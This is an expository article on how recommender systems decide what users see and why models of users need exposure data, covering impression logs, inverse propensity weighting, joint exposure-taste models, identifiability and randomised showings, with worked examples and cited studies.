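# Simulating what recommender systems showed people, and why models of users need it

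## What a feed shows, and how little of it is recorded

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. Social networks use recommenders to fill feeds, shops to suggest products, and scholarly search services to suggest papers. A recommender chooses from far more items than anyone could look through, so its choices determine much of what people get to read, watch or buy. Researchers who want to measure how much those choices matter need to know both what the recommender showed and what the person then did, but they can usually find out only what the person did.

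### One session

When a user opens Facebook, its software first gathers the user's inventory, which is everything it could show them at that moment. Meta, which owns Facebook, defines inventory as all new posts, and older posts with new activity, from the user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, minus posts that Facebook has flagged for breaking its rules. In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) put the average inventory at more than 1,000 posts per user per day.

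A lightweight model then cuts the inventory to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026. Other models, more than 100 by Meta's count, predict how likely the user is to comment on, share, or scroll past each remaining post. The system combines these predictions into one relevance score per post, sorts the posts by score, and then adds advertisements and recommended posts from accounts the user isn't connected to.

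The user scrolls for a few minutes and never gets near the end. The post in 300th place was selected and scored, but it never reached the screen. Perhaps 60 posts did. The user pauses on some of them, likes one, and closes the app.

Exposure means that an item reached a user's screen, whether or not anyone recorded it. An impression is one recorded showing of one item. An interaction is something the user does with an item, such as a click, a like or a reply.

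Twitter, now X, gave figures for its whole platform in 2023. People posted roughly 500 million tweets a day, and for each request the software picked about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half the tweets in the finished feed came from accounts the user did not follow. Twitter ran this process about 5 billion times a day and served over 150 billion tweets to people's devices. If all of those tweets came through this process, each run delivered about 30, or one candidate in fifty. These figures describe an older system. X released new source code in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and X (2026) describes a feed now ranked by a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The new system still draws on both followed and unfollowed accounts.

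Users also see content outside the main feed. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lists "Explore" pages, search results, notifications, and direct visits to profiles. A different model may drive each of these.

### Shown, ignored, never shown

Pérez Maurera, who works at a company that builds recommenders, and three co-authors reviewed 43 papers on systems that learn from impressions as well as interactions. Their survey, Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2024), *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, begins with a simple division of the catalogue. Call the whole catalogue A, the items that reached the user's screen B, and the items the user acted on C. Then:

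- D = A − B holds the items the user never had on screen.
- E = A − C holds the items the user did not act on.

E contains everything in D, plus B − C, the items that reached the screen and got no response. Someone who knows only the catalogue and the interactions can work out E exactly, but cannot tell which of its items are in D and which are in B − C.

The division assumes that every interaction starts from something the recommender displayed, but people also find things for themselves. According to the documentation of *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), a dataset from a streaming service, a user who ignored every item in a recommended list may have reached one of those items later through search.

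The word "impression" also has more than one meaning. Pérez Maurera and colleagues use it for the whole list on a user's screen at a given time, and call a single entry an "impressed item". Other researchers call the list a slate or an exposure. Here an impression is one showing of one item, as in the Knight Institute essay.

Users act on only a small fraction of what recommender systems show them. *From Preference into Decision Making*, by Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues, used a year of logs, from January 2017 to January 2018, from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. The logs contain 45 million displays of a film to a user and 1.16 million positive actions, or one action for about 39 displays. A MovieLens page holds 24 films, so on average a user acted on fewer than one film per page. The public datasets that Pérez Maurera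 and colleagues reviewed have a median of 18.58 impressions per interaction, and in one set of online advertisements the figure is 143.

### What a missing click means

Suppose a user's record contains no click on a post about local politics. The user may have disliked the post, or may have overlooked it during the second it was on the screen. Or the post may never have been on the screen, in which case the missing click carries no information about the user's taste.

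A log of impressions rules the last possibility in or out, but it does not separate dislike from inattention. Dislike is the rarer of the two, at least for films. *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems* (2018) reports a survey that the MovieLens researchers ran inside a live film recommender, asking users about films they had been shown and had passed over. In 38.6% of the answers the user had not noticed the film, and in 5.8% the user expected not to enjoy it. IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation systems* gives the remaining shares: 18.2% were not in the mood or the right situation, 14.6% had already watched the film, 9.5% preferred something else on the page, 6.9% meant to look into it later, and another 5.8% had already decided to watch it.

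These shares come from people who agreed to answer questions on a film site, and they would look different elsewhere. For example, few people skip a news post because they saw it last year. But the reasons people skip things still matter in practice. In the *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a computer science workshop, a member of the team noted that some of these reasons are grounds for not showing the item again, while others are grounds for showing it.

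A little behavioural evidence also comes from experiments with a research-paper recommender. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) found that about 2–3% of recommendations were first clicked only on the second or third showing. The paper notes that the user's interests may have changed in the meantime, perhaps because of the recommendations themselves. Either way, for these recommendations, the lack of a click on the first showing was a poor guide to what the user did later.

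Clicks are also an imperfect signal of interest. In a survey for *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), 68% of users said that when a product in an online shop interests them, they click through to its page, so about a third may be interested without clicking. Only 6% said they never hesitate over what a recommender offers them.

About two-thirds of the recommender systems that Pérez Maurera and colleagues reviewed treat items the user saw and ignored as items the user dislikes. This can ruin a model's recommendations. Zhao and colleagues trained one simple model of taste on MovieLens twice, with different examples of "unwanted" films. The first run used a random sample from the catalogue, and the second used films the user had been shown and ignored. The researchers scored each version by how well its top eight recommendations matched what users went on to choose, with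 higher scores being better. The first version scored 0.104 and the second 0.0006. A variant that learned only to rank one film above another did about equally well with both kinds of example (0.106 and 0.114).

The collapse probably happened because the recommender had already picked most of the ignored films as good matches for that user. A model that learns to push them away is therefore pushing away films much like the ones the user enjoys, and it learns nothing about the rest of the catalogue.

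*Modeling Dynamic Missingness of Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes missing responses as a mixture of negative and unknown feedback. Separating the two requires either a record of what users were shown or an assumption about it.

### User models, loops and bubbles

A user model predicts what a person will do, given their history and what a recommender shows them. It differs from the recommender's own representation of the user. *Position Paper on Simulating Privacy Dynamics in Recommender Systems* (2021) distinguishes the two by giving each simulated person a full set of preferences, only some of which are available to the recommender. A separate rule determines which items the person picks from the list they are shown.

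Exposure matters because of that last rule. If a researcher fits a user model to a history with no political clicks, the model will predict that the user does not care for politics. That prediction may be quite wrong if the recommender never offered any political items. It will also fail as soon as someone changes the recommender, which is usually the case the researcher wants to study.

The recommender has a similar difficulty with its own data, because it learns from behaviour that its earlier choices shaped. This cycle is called a feedback loop. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) gives the steps: people consume items, their consumption leaves traces, the algorithm trains on the traces and makes recommendations, and people consume more, partly in response. A user who clicks on two of the ten cycling posts in a feed will get more cycling posts, and so more chances to click on them. The list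 of accounts a user follows is also part of the loop, because the ranking draws on it and people can only follow accounts they have come across.

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by personalised selection. Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, describe it as a limit on exposure to diverse perspectives that arises when a system favours content in line with the user's beliefs. Someone who follows only members of one party and reads their posts in a chronological feed (newest first) has a narrow view of politics, but this isn't a filter bubble because no personalised ranking produced it. A narrow feed is therefore weak evidence of a filter bubble until someone has worked out how wide the feed would have been without personalised selection.

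A user's counterfactual exposure is what they would have seen under a different recommender, or under none. Researchers often use the chronological feed as the comparison, which is convenient but less neutral than it looks. The Knight Institute essay illustrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts with identical interests. For 50 rounds, the simulated recommender boosts an arbitrary group of accounts in the ranking, and each user follows each account on their feed with a probability of 5%. The essay then compares how often the favoured accounts appear in the ranked feed and in a chronological feed. If the boost has since become small, the ranking seems to put the favoured accounts at a disadvantage, because the extra followers they gained from the earlier boost make them appear more often in the chronological feed too.

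### Who has the record

Platforms know a lot about exposure because their ranking depends on it. The signals Meta lists for predicting whether a user will scroll past a post include the post's position in the feed, the average time the user spends on each post, and how often the user quickly scrolled past posts by the same friend in the past seven days. Another Meta signal is the number of clicks, likes and comments on a post divided by its views. Computing these signals requires logging what was on the screen and which posts people did not interact with.

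Outsiders normally have public data: posts, replies, follows and likes. In the terms of the division above, they have C and can guess at A. Guidotti and colleagues start from this position, with a network of users and their visible behaviour but no recommendations.

Published code is of limited help in finding out what people were shown. When Twitter released its ranking software in 2023, CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, pointed out that key parameters, model weights and data were missing. X's May 2026 release is an improvement because it includes a pipeline that outsiders can run from end to end, but a working ranker is not a log of which posts reached which people in the past.

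Some companies have released impression logs for research. Pérez Maurera and colleagues found only five such public datasets from before 2020, and thirteen by the time of their survey. Companies have reasons to withhold these logs, which expose their users' interests and how their own systems work. The law now gives some researchers a limited claim to platform data.

*Modeling Social Media Recommendation Impacts Using Academic Networks* (Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the platforms altogether by using academics as a stand-in for social media users, because publication records are large, public and fairly complete. In what follows, "author" therefore means either someone who posts on a social network or an academic who publishes papers. An academic's interactions are citations and co-authored papers. Their exposure is every paper, topic and colleague that a search engine,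 an alert or a recommender showed them. Less of this exposure is recorded than on a social network, because no single company has a log of it.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with theory and by studying recorded impressions and randomly chosen items. They have also simulated what academics might have seen and how users and recommenders influence each other over time. Others run automated accounts on live platforms, capture the feeds of real users, or change what people see and measure the result.

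## Why behaviour alone cannot separate taste from exposure

Suppose that 100 people use an app and 18 of them click on a certain post. The company that runs the app knows whose screens the post reached. A researcher outside the company knows only about the 18 clicks. If people can click only on what reaches their screens, the chance of a click is the product of two other chances:

P(click) = P(shown) × P(click if shown)

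P(shown), the propensity, depends mainly on the recommender. P(click if shown) depends mainly on the person's taste, so we can call it "liking" for short.

The researcher knows that the product is 0.18 but does not know either factor. The recommender may have shown the post to 90 people, a fifth of whom clicked (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or to only 20 people, 18 of whom clicked (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). Any other pair with the same product also fits, such as a propensity of 0.6 and a liking of 0.3. The liking could be anything from 0.18, if everyone saw the post, up to 1.

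This doesn't matter as long as the recommender stays the same, because every one of these pairs predicts about 18 clicks from the next 100 similar people. But suppose the company switches to a recommender that shows the post to everyone. If the liking is 0.2, about 20 people will click, and if it is 0.9, about 90 will. The 18 clicks support both predictions equally well. More clicks would not help. With 180,000 clicks from a million people, the researcher would know the product of exposure and liking very precisely but still could not separate the two. The company's impression log would make this possible. If it recorded 90 showings, for example, the 18 clicks would mean a liking of 0.2.

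The problem is worst when nobody has clicked on an item, because an item with a propensity of zero gets no clicks however much users would like it. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) makes this point about the ebooks that university libraries buy in bulk. A newly bought ebook always starts out unseen and unused, and a system that relies on past use cannot recommend it until someone finds it another way.

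### Counting each click by how unlikely it was

If the researcher does know the propensities, they can weight each observation by the inverse of its propensity. Survey statisticians have long done this. If a survey reaches only one in five young people, they count each young person's answer five times. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought the method to recommender systems. It compares showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. In both cases the researcher wants to know how a new policy would perform, but sees results only for the treatments people received.

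Let Y stand for what a given user would do with a given item if it were on the screen, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Let P be the propensity for that user and item. The researcher wants the average of Y over every pair of user and item. Averaging over the pairs that the recommender happened to show gives the wrong answer, because a recommender tends to pick pairs with a high Y. So the researcher divides each observed Y by its propensity before adding up:

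estimate = (sum of Y ÷ P over the pairs shown) ÷ (number of all pairs)

Each pair enters the sum with probability P, its propensity, and adds Y ÷ P when it does. On average it therefore adds P × (Y ÷ P) = Y, the same amount it would add if the researcher could see everything. This holds for every pair, so the estimate is right on average. Researchers call this method inverse propensity weighting or inverse propensity scoring.

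Y can also be a rating. Schnabel and colleagues use inverse propensity weighting to measure how wrong a model's predicted ratings are. They used a model to fill in the gaps in a set of film ratings, which gave them a full table of "true" ratings. They then revealed 5% of the table, with high ratings more likely to appear than low ones, as happens when people mostly rate films they like. One set of predictions gave five stars to a number of one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. Over the full table, the average errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Over the visible ratings alone they were 0.011 and 0.173, so the first set looked far better even though it was much worse. With inverse propensity weighting, the estimates from the visible ratings were 0.102 and 0.026, the same as over the full table.

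For the post with 18 clicks, the weighted total is 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 if the propensity was 0.9 and 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 if it was 0.2, matching the two earlier predictions. Weighting gives an answer only if the propensity is already known, because it can't determine which propensity is correct.

Weighting also becomes unreliable for items that the recommender rarely shows. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people would click on a post if they saw it. If each person has a 50% chance of seeing it, each click counts as two, and the estimate of the total will usually be within about 14 of the true 200. If each person has a 1% chance, each click counts as 100, only two people click on average, and the typical error grows to about 141. Nobody clicks in 13% of cases, which makes the estimate zero, and five or more people click in about 5% of cases, which makes it at least 500. The estimate would still average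 200 over many repetitions, but the researcher has data from only one.

A common remedy is to divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of pairs. This usually makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. Another is to treat very small propensities as larger than they are. In the example, treating the 1% as 2% halves each weight, so the estimate averages 100, which is far too low, but it varies so much less that its typical error falls from 141 to about 122. Schnabel and colleagues derive an error bound that shows this trade-off in general.

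Neither remedy helps when the propensity is zero. If the recommender never shows the post to anyone under 30, no clicks from people under 30 can enter the sum. The formula leaves these people out, which has the same effect as assuming that none of them would click. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every propensity is above zero. This is a strong assumption for a real feed. A ranker that sorts posts by score and shows the top 60 has no randomness, so the post ranked 300th for a user at a given moment has a propensity of zero.

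A company that adds some randomness to its own ranking can calculate the propensities. Everyone else has to estimate them, and errors in those estimates bias the result. If the true propensity is 0.2 and the researcher uses 0.9, the result will be too low by a factor of 4.5. Schnabel and colleagues try two ways of estimating propensities. One requires a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items. The other predicts the propensity from known characteristics of the user and the item, and assumes that nothing else affects both what people see and what they like. A friend's recommendation, for example, would break that assumption.

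Weighting reduced error with both ways of estimating propensities. On song ratings from Yahoo, it cut the average squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989, using propensities estimated partly from 5% of those random ratings. On a smaller set of coat ratings from an online shop, it cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093, using propensities estimated only from characteristics such as the shopper's age and whether the shop was promoting the coat. The improvement was larger where the researchers had some random data, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

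In these two datasets, "propensity" means the chance that a user rated an item, which combines the chance of coming across it with the decision to rate it. That is good enough for correcting the ratings, but it does not measure how often the item was on the screen.

### Estimating exposure and taste together

*Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that does not need known propensities. It treats whether a user saw an item as a hidden variable and estimates it from the clicks, together with the user's tastes. The method builds on matrix factorisation, a standard technique that gives every user and every item a list of numbers (100 in these experiments). To predict a user's score for an item, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

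Liang and colleagues add one variable per pair, which is 1 if the user saw the item and 0 if not. If it is 0, there can be no click. If it is 1, the predicted score determines how likely a click is. A click proves that the variable was 1, but when there is no click it could be either. The method then goes round in a loop:

1. Start with random lists of numbers for users and items, and a starting guess for each item's propensity.
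2. For every pair without a click, calculate the chance that the user saw the item anyway.
3. Refit the users' and items' numbers, giving each missing click a weight equal to the chance from step 2. Real clicks get a weight of 1.
4. Set each item's propensity to roughly the average of those chances over all users, counting clicks as 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when recommendations for some held-back data no longer improve.

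Step 2 is an application of Bayes' rule. If m is the item's propensity and q is the user's chance of clicking if shown, then

P(shown, given no click) = m(1 − q) ÷ [m(1 − q) + (1 − m)]

Suppose half of all users come across a song, so m = 0.5, and a listener hasn't played it. If they had a 90% chance of playing it once they saw it (q = 0.9), the probability that they came across it is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%. If they had a 10% chance, the probability is 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47%. The method therefore attributes a devoted fan's missing play mostly to not having come across the song, and hardly counts it against the fan's taste. A missing play counts for much more when the listener was unlikely to enjoy the song. Liang and colleagues use a bell curve around the predicted score in place of 1 − q, but the reasoning is the same.

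One real listener had played only songs by Radiohead and Interpol, two alternative rock bands. For most other songs, the model raised its estimate of the chance that this person had come across them, so the missing plays counted as real evidence of a lack of interest. It lowered the estimate for the Radiohead and Interpol songs the person had not played. Another listener mostly played indie rock, including songs by Florence and the Machine, but the training data contained no plays of that band's "Dog Days Are Over" or of a similarly popular Katy Perry song. The model attributed the first missing play to lack of exposure and the second to lack of interest. The listener had in fact liked "Dog Days Are Over" enough to play it, but the researchers had held that play back for testing.

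But the same loop can stop at its starting values when we run it on the single post with 18 clicks, with one propensity and one liking for everybody. If we start from a propensity of 0.9 and a liking of 0.2, the formula gives 88% of the 82 people who did not click as having seen the post, which is 72 people. Adding the 18 who clicked makes 90, and 18 out of 90 is 0.2, so nothing changes and the loop stops. If we start from a propensity of 0.2 and a liking of 0.9, the formula gives 2 of the 82 as having seen the post. That makes 20 people in all, and 18 out of 20 is 0.9, so the loop stops there too.

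With many users and items, the loop has more information to use, but only because Liang and colleagues make assumptions about taste and exposure. They assume a limited set of numbers captures everyone's taste, and that exposure depends on an item's popularity or on something else known about it. For papers, they used topics, since a computer scientist has probably come across a given computer science paper but not a given molecular biology paper. For restaurants and other venues, they used location. If these assumptions are wrong, the answer will be too. For example, a Radiohead fan who is tired of a song and always skips it looks just like a fan who has never heard of it.

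The model improved recommendations modestly over a standard method that gives all missing clicks the same low weight. On data from Mendeley, a service where researchers save papers, the share of held-back papers that appeared in a user's top 20 rose from 0.128 to 0.139, and to 0.144 when the model used the papers' topics. On data about visits to venues, the equivalent share fell slightly, from 0.122 to 0.118.

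### When different explanations fit equally well

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if no two values of it would produce the same pattern of data. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, argue that exposure is not identifiable from user feedback, because a researcher can change the assumed chances of exposure and adjust the assumed tastes to match without changing any of the observed data. They add that a model trained on feedback while ignoring exposure may infer different tastes for the same users if a different recommender collected the data.

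Researchers often get around this with the click model, which writes the chance of a click as P(shown) × P(relevant). This resembles the formula at the start of this section but adds an assumption. It replaces the chance of a click among people who saw the item with the chance that the item is relevant to a person, whether or not they saw it. Xu and colleagues show that the two are equal only if relevance has nothing to do with exposure once the known characteristics of user and item are taken into account.

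Good recommenders are designed to show posts to the people most likely to enjoy them, so the click rate among those people can overstate how much everyone else would like a post. Suppose a recommender shows a post about cycling to 20 keen cyclists out of 100 people, and 18 of them click. If the other 80 people each have a 10% chance of clicking, showing the post to everyone would bring 26 clicks on average. Applying the cyclists' 90% click rate to everyone would predict 90. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) describes the same problem in personal search, where the system moves relevant results to more visible positions, so relevance raises the chance of being seen.

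Research on search engines has shown that it helps to have data on the same item in different positions. A search engine's log includes the position of each result, and people are less likely to notice results further down. Suppose one result gets clicks from 18% of users when it is at the top and 9% when it is second. Users must then notice the second position half as often as the first. If another result has only ever been second and gets clicks from 12%, it would get 24% at the top, so it is the more relevant of the two. This comparison is possible only because one of them appeared in both positions.

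*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this into an exact test. It represents each position, or any other condition that affects whether people notice an item, as a dot, and joins two dots whenever the same item has appeared under both conditions. Under the click model, researchers can recover the items' relative relevance from the data if and only if the dots form a single connected network. Otherwise, they can swap some items between positions and collect more clicks, or treat two conditions as equivalent and accept some error. If every showing has unique circumstances, a model could attribute every difference in clicks to those circumstances and rate all items as equally relevant.

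Even when the dots are connected, the data give only relative relevance. If users notice 100% of top results, the two results in the example have a relevance of 0.18 and 0.24. If they notice only half, the figures are 0.36 and 0.48. The order is the same, and a search engine needs only the order. But someone who wants to predict whether to expect 20 clicks or 90 needs the absolute figure. To calculate it, they must know how often users notice the result in at least one specific position.

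*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that the same item does not always have to appear in different positions. If similar items do, a model that predicts relevance from the items' characteristics can make roughly the same comparison. The paper tries to explain an odd finding from industry, that models trained on a search engine's clicks tend to perform worse when its ranking is better. One reason is that a good ranker keeps putting the same results in the same places. The other is that the ranker that collected the data can make the model's errors worse, especially when those errors are correlated with an item's position. If the model describes users' behaviour perfectly, the ranker introduces no bias.

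Separating taste from exposure requires a record of where each item appeared. Outsiders who have only clicks, replies or citations don't know under which conditions each item was shown, so they can't even plot the data points.

### Preparing for the worst case

Xu and colleagues propose looking for predictions that are reasonably accurate whatever the true exposure was, instead of trying to find the true exposure. In the simple example, suppose the researcher is sure only that the propensity was between 0.2 and 0.9. Showing the post to everyone would then bring between 20 and 90 clicks. A prediction of 55 would be off by 35 at either end of that range, and any other prediction could be off by more. Statisticians call this a minimax choice, because it minimises the maximum error. If the researcher could narrow the propensity to between 0.3 and 0.6, the prediction would be 45 and the largest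 possible error 15.

For a full recommender, the method is a contest between two models. One model, f, predicts what users like. Its opponent, g, chooses the propensities, and tries to choose them so that the errors of f look as large as possible after inverse propensity weighting. The two take turns to adjust:

f minimises, and g maximises: average of (error of f ÷ propensity from g) − α × (error of g)

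Without the second term, g could produce absurd propensities. Ideally that term would keep g close to the recommender that produced the exposure, but nobody outside the company knows what that was. Xu and colleagues therefore require g to predict users' feedback well, and the number α determines how strictly. In place of the missing data, they assume that the old recommender was itself a model of users' preferences, so a model that predicts feedback well will resemble it. They also assume that no propensity is zero or very close to it.

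The most useful test used eight live experiments on Walmart's shopping site, where the researchers worked. They compared ways of evaluating recommenders on past data by how closely each matched the live results. When success meant having the right item among the top five, the average squared error was 0.18 for the standard evaluation, 0.14 for evaluations that used a fixed set of propensities, and 0.12 for the minimax version. Eight experiments are not many, and the results varied a good deal between them, but tests against what real users did when the recommender changed are rare. The researchers also say that the minimax contest can go wrong if α and the other settings are poorly chosen.

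Later work has developed the idea of planning for a range of possible exposures. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher assumes a limit on how far the true propensity may be from the estimate and trains the model for the worst case within that limit. If the estimate for the post is 0.4 and the truth may be half or double that, the expected number of clicks is between 22.5 and 90. *PUID* (2026) names data fusion as the other main approach to hidden influences on exposure, such as a user's financial situation. As its title suggests, *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) takes this second approach, adding a small amount of unbiased data.

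### Making up the missing showings

Two more recent methods try to fill in the missing exposure itself, and each needs its own assumption to do so.

*REST* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses recommenders whose behaviour changes over time. An online shop promotes flowers before Valentine's Day and electronics on Black Friday, so a propensity that is right for one week will be wrong for another. *REST* treats these "exposure strategies" as hidden categories and tries to infer them from users' ratings, the items and a network of friends. The paper proves that if the model recovers the joint distribution of friendships, exposures, ratings, items and strategies, it can work out how a user would rate an item they have never been shown. However, nobody observes the strategies, and the proof does not show that the model recovers them.

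REST also needs examples of items that a user was not shown, along with the rating the user would have given. It takes items that the user has not rated but a certain number of their friends have, and gives each one the most common rating among those friends. This assumes, as Cai and colleagues say, that friends have similar interests and behave in similar ways. But the friends chose to rate the item, so their ratings have the same selection bias that the method is meant to remove. The user may also have seen the item and ignored it, in which case the method wrongly treats it as an item they were not shown.

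REST predicted ratings a little better than the best of the other methods. On the review site Epinions, the average error fell from 0.824 to 0.801 rating points, and on Yelp from 0.940 to 0.916. On a third site, Ciao, it fell from 0.739 to 0.732, a drop smaller than REST's variation between runs.

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, use the order and timing of a person's actions. For each item that a user interacted with, they invent three further showings:

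- The most similar item, at the same moment, because recommenders often show related items together.
- A popular item, at the same moment, because popular items appear everywhere.
- The same item, at a very slightly different moment, because items tend to stay in a feed for a while.

A model learns to distinguish these invented showings and the real interaction from randomly chosen items and times. It outputs a propensity that changes over time, which the method uses for inverse propensity weighting, with recent actions counting more. When the system learns what the user likes, the invented showings also serve as examples of items the user saw and passed over.

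That second purpose may be less risky than it looks. Zhao and colleagues' simple model did badly when it learned from ignored films, but Huang and colleagues train theirs to rank one item above another, like the variant that was not harmed.

On just over half a million MovieLens ratings, the share of cases in which the user's next film was among the top ten recommendations rose from 0.495 to 0.556 for one type of model. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting, which uses neither timing nor invented showings, reached 0.531. Removing only the timing made almost no difference for that model (0.555), though it mattered somewhat more for another. So the invented showings seem to contribute more than the timing. The data contain no record of exposure, so it is unknown whether any of the invented showings resemble what users really saw.

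### Three questions about the same 18 clicks

How much this matters depends on what the user model is for. The table uses the post with 18 clicks again. The last row assumes that a chronological feed would have shown the post to 50 people and that everyone likes it equally.

| Question | Shown to 90, liking 0.2 | Shown to 20, liking 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the next 100 people will click under the same recommender? | 18 | 18 |
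| How many will click if a new recommender shows the post to everyone? | 20 | 90 |
| How many clicks did the recommender add, compared with a chronological feed? | 8 more (18 against 10) | 27 fewer (18 against 45) |

Predicting behaviour under the same recommender does not require counterfactual exposure, because the old clicks already contain the recommender's effect, and the new ones will too if it keeps working the same way. A record of actual exposure may still improve the prediction but is not required. However, the recommender may not stay the same, because companies replace their rankers, and even when they do not, the feedback loop keeps changing what the recommender shows, which some researchers correct for in simulations. A model trained on last year's behaviour may therefore be used to predict behaviour under a changed recommender, even if nobody planned the change.

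Predicting behaviour under a changed recommender requires counterfactual exposure. The researcher needs to know what the new recommender would show, and how people would respond to items the old one never showed them. The first is easy for the engineers building the new recommender. The methods above address the second, but most of the evidence for them does not really test it. Liang and colleagues, for example, held back a random part of the same users' clicks and checked whether their model could predict them. The old recommender had influenced those clicks too, so a model could do well by learning the recommender's patterns along with the users' tastes. The Walmart experiments and the ratings of randomly chosen songs are better evidence, because something other than the old recommender decided what people responded to.

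Attributing behaviour to the recommender also requires counterfactual exposure, which is what people would have seen without the recommender. In the table, the recommender either brought the post extra clicks or lost it more than half the clicks it could have had, and the click data cannot show which. An impression log would show which value for liking is right, but even a perfect log does not record the feed that was not shown.

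Liang and colleagues point out that, in their model, the predicted score is also the effect of showing a user an item, because a user who is not shown the item cannot click on it. But this effect compares being shown an item with never coming across it, and people come across things in many ways. If a recommender shows an academic a stranger's paper and the two later write a paper together, the recommendation may have led to the collaboration, or they may have been about to meet at a conference anyway. To say how much the recommender contributed, a researcher has to estimate how likely that meeting was.

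## Evidence from recorded impressions and randomly shown items

An impression log lists what a recommender put on each user's screen, ideally with the time, the position and the user's response. A public example is *ContentWise Impressions*, the dataset mentioned earlier. ContentWise, which supplies recommendations to a film and TV streaming company, matched its own log of recommendations with the company's log of what viewers did over about four months in 2018 and 2019.

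A viewer of this service sees a grid of titles. Each row is a list from one algorithm, and different rows can come from different algorithms, some of them not personalised. The dataset has three parts:

- **Interactions (10,457,810).** Each has a time, an account, a title and a type. Views make up 58.5%, visits to a title's page 39.3%, purchases 2.1% and ratings 0.09%. For views, the log also gives the point at which the viewer stopped.
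- **Lists with a response (307,453).** Each has its position on the screen, its titles in order, and an identifier that also appears next to the resulting interaction.
- **Lists with no response (23,342,617).** Each has an account, a position and the titles in order.

In the ContentWise log, viewers responded to about one list in 77. Lists with no response have no timestamp, so a researcher cannot tell whether a viewer passed over a series before or after watching it. The log also leaves out rows that the streaming company added, so a viewer who ignored every ContentWise row may have picked something from one of those. A whole family may also share one account.

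Pérez Maurera and colleagues call a log "contextual" if it ties each interaction to the list it came from, and "global" if it does not. A global log might record that someone was shown three films this week and clicked on one. A contextual log also records whether the three films were on the screen together. If they were, the click is evidence that the user preferred that film to the other two. The click is much weaker evidence if the other two appeared on a different day, when the user was in a hurry. Only four of the public datasets in the survey are contextual, and they come from the streaming service, a news site, an online marketplace and an online game. The game's data also cover periods before and after it introduced a recommender, which is rare.

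### What an ignored item means

Pérez Maurera and colleagues found 1,351 papers for their survey through five academic search engines. They kept the 352 from leading journals and conferences, then narrowed these to the 43 about recommenders that use impressions. One paper describes two recommenders, so the survey covers 44. Of these, 29 treat an ignored item as one the user dislikes, 13 treat it as neutral, one treats it as something the user likes, and one has no stated interpretation. Most assume an interpretation, and only 11 try to learn from data what the lack of a response means.

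The choice can greatly change a user model. Suppose a feed shows someone ten posts about cycling and two about chess, and they click on two cycling posts and one chess post.

- If ignored posts signal dislike, the model has two votes for cycling and eight against, and one vote each way for chess. It concludes that this person prefers chess. The more often the old recommender showed a topic, the more chances it had to collect votes against it.
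- If ignored posts are neutral, the model has two votes for cycling and one for chess, and it leans towards cycling. But the person also had five times as many chances to click on cycling, and this reading ignores that.
- If ignored posts signal mild liking, on the grounds that the recommender had some reason to pick them, the model has ten votes of varying strength for cycling. It now partly copies the old recommender's opinion of the user.

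None of these readings is safe for every item. Some recommenders instead accumulate evidence over repeated showings. One in the survey divides the number of times a user has seen an item by three, rounds down, and puts the items with the lowest result first. An item the user has seen twice therefore still ranks with the new ones, but after a third showing it drops behind them. Another multiplies an item's score by a factor that depends on how often the user has seen it, how many days have passed since the last time, and where on the screen it was. Both give little weight to one ignored showing and more to ten. This fits the MovieLens survey described earlier, in which many users had not noticed the film.

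### Showing items at random

An impression log still reflects the old recommender's choices. If the company showed the post with 18 clicks only to keen cyclists, the log will record that, but not how anyone else would have responded. To find out, the company has to show the post to people the recommender would not have chosen. Suppose it shows the post to 1,000 people picked at random and 200 of them click. The liking among users in general is then about 0.2, give or take 0.025, and estimating it doesn't require a model of the recommender. Random showing also gives every item in the pool a propensity above zero, which inverse propensity weighting requires.

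Setting aside a random part of an ordinary log does not have the same effect as showing users random items. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out that popular items dominate such a log, so they also dominate any random sample of it.

Showing random items costs companies money because it fills feeds with things people do not want. The older public datasets of random showings are small. The Yahoo song ratings from the previous section include ten random songs for each of 5,400 users, and the coat ratings include 16 random coats for each of 290 shoppers. Two larger datasets come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users.

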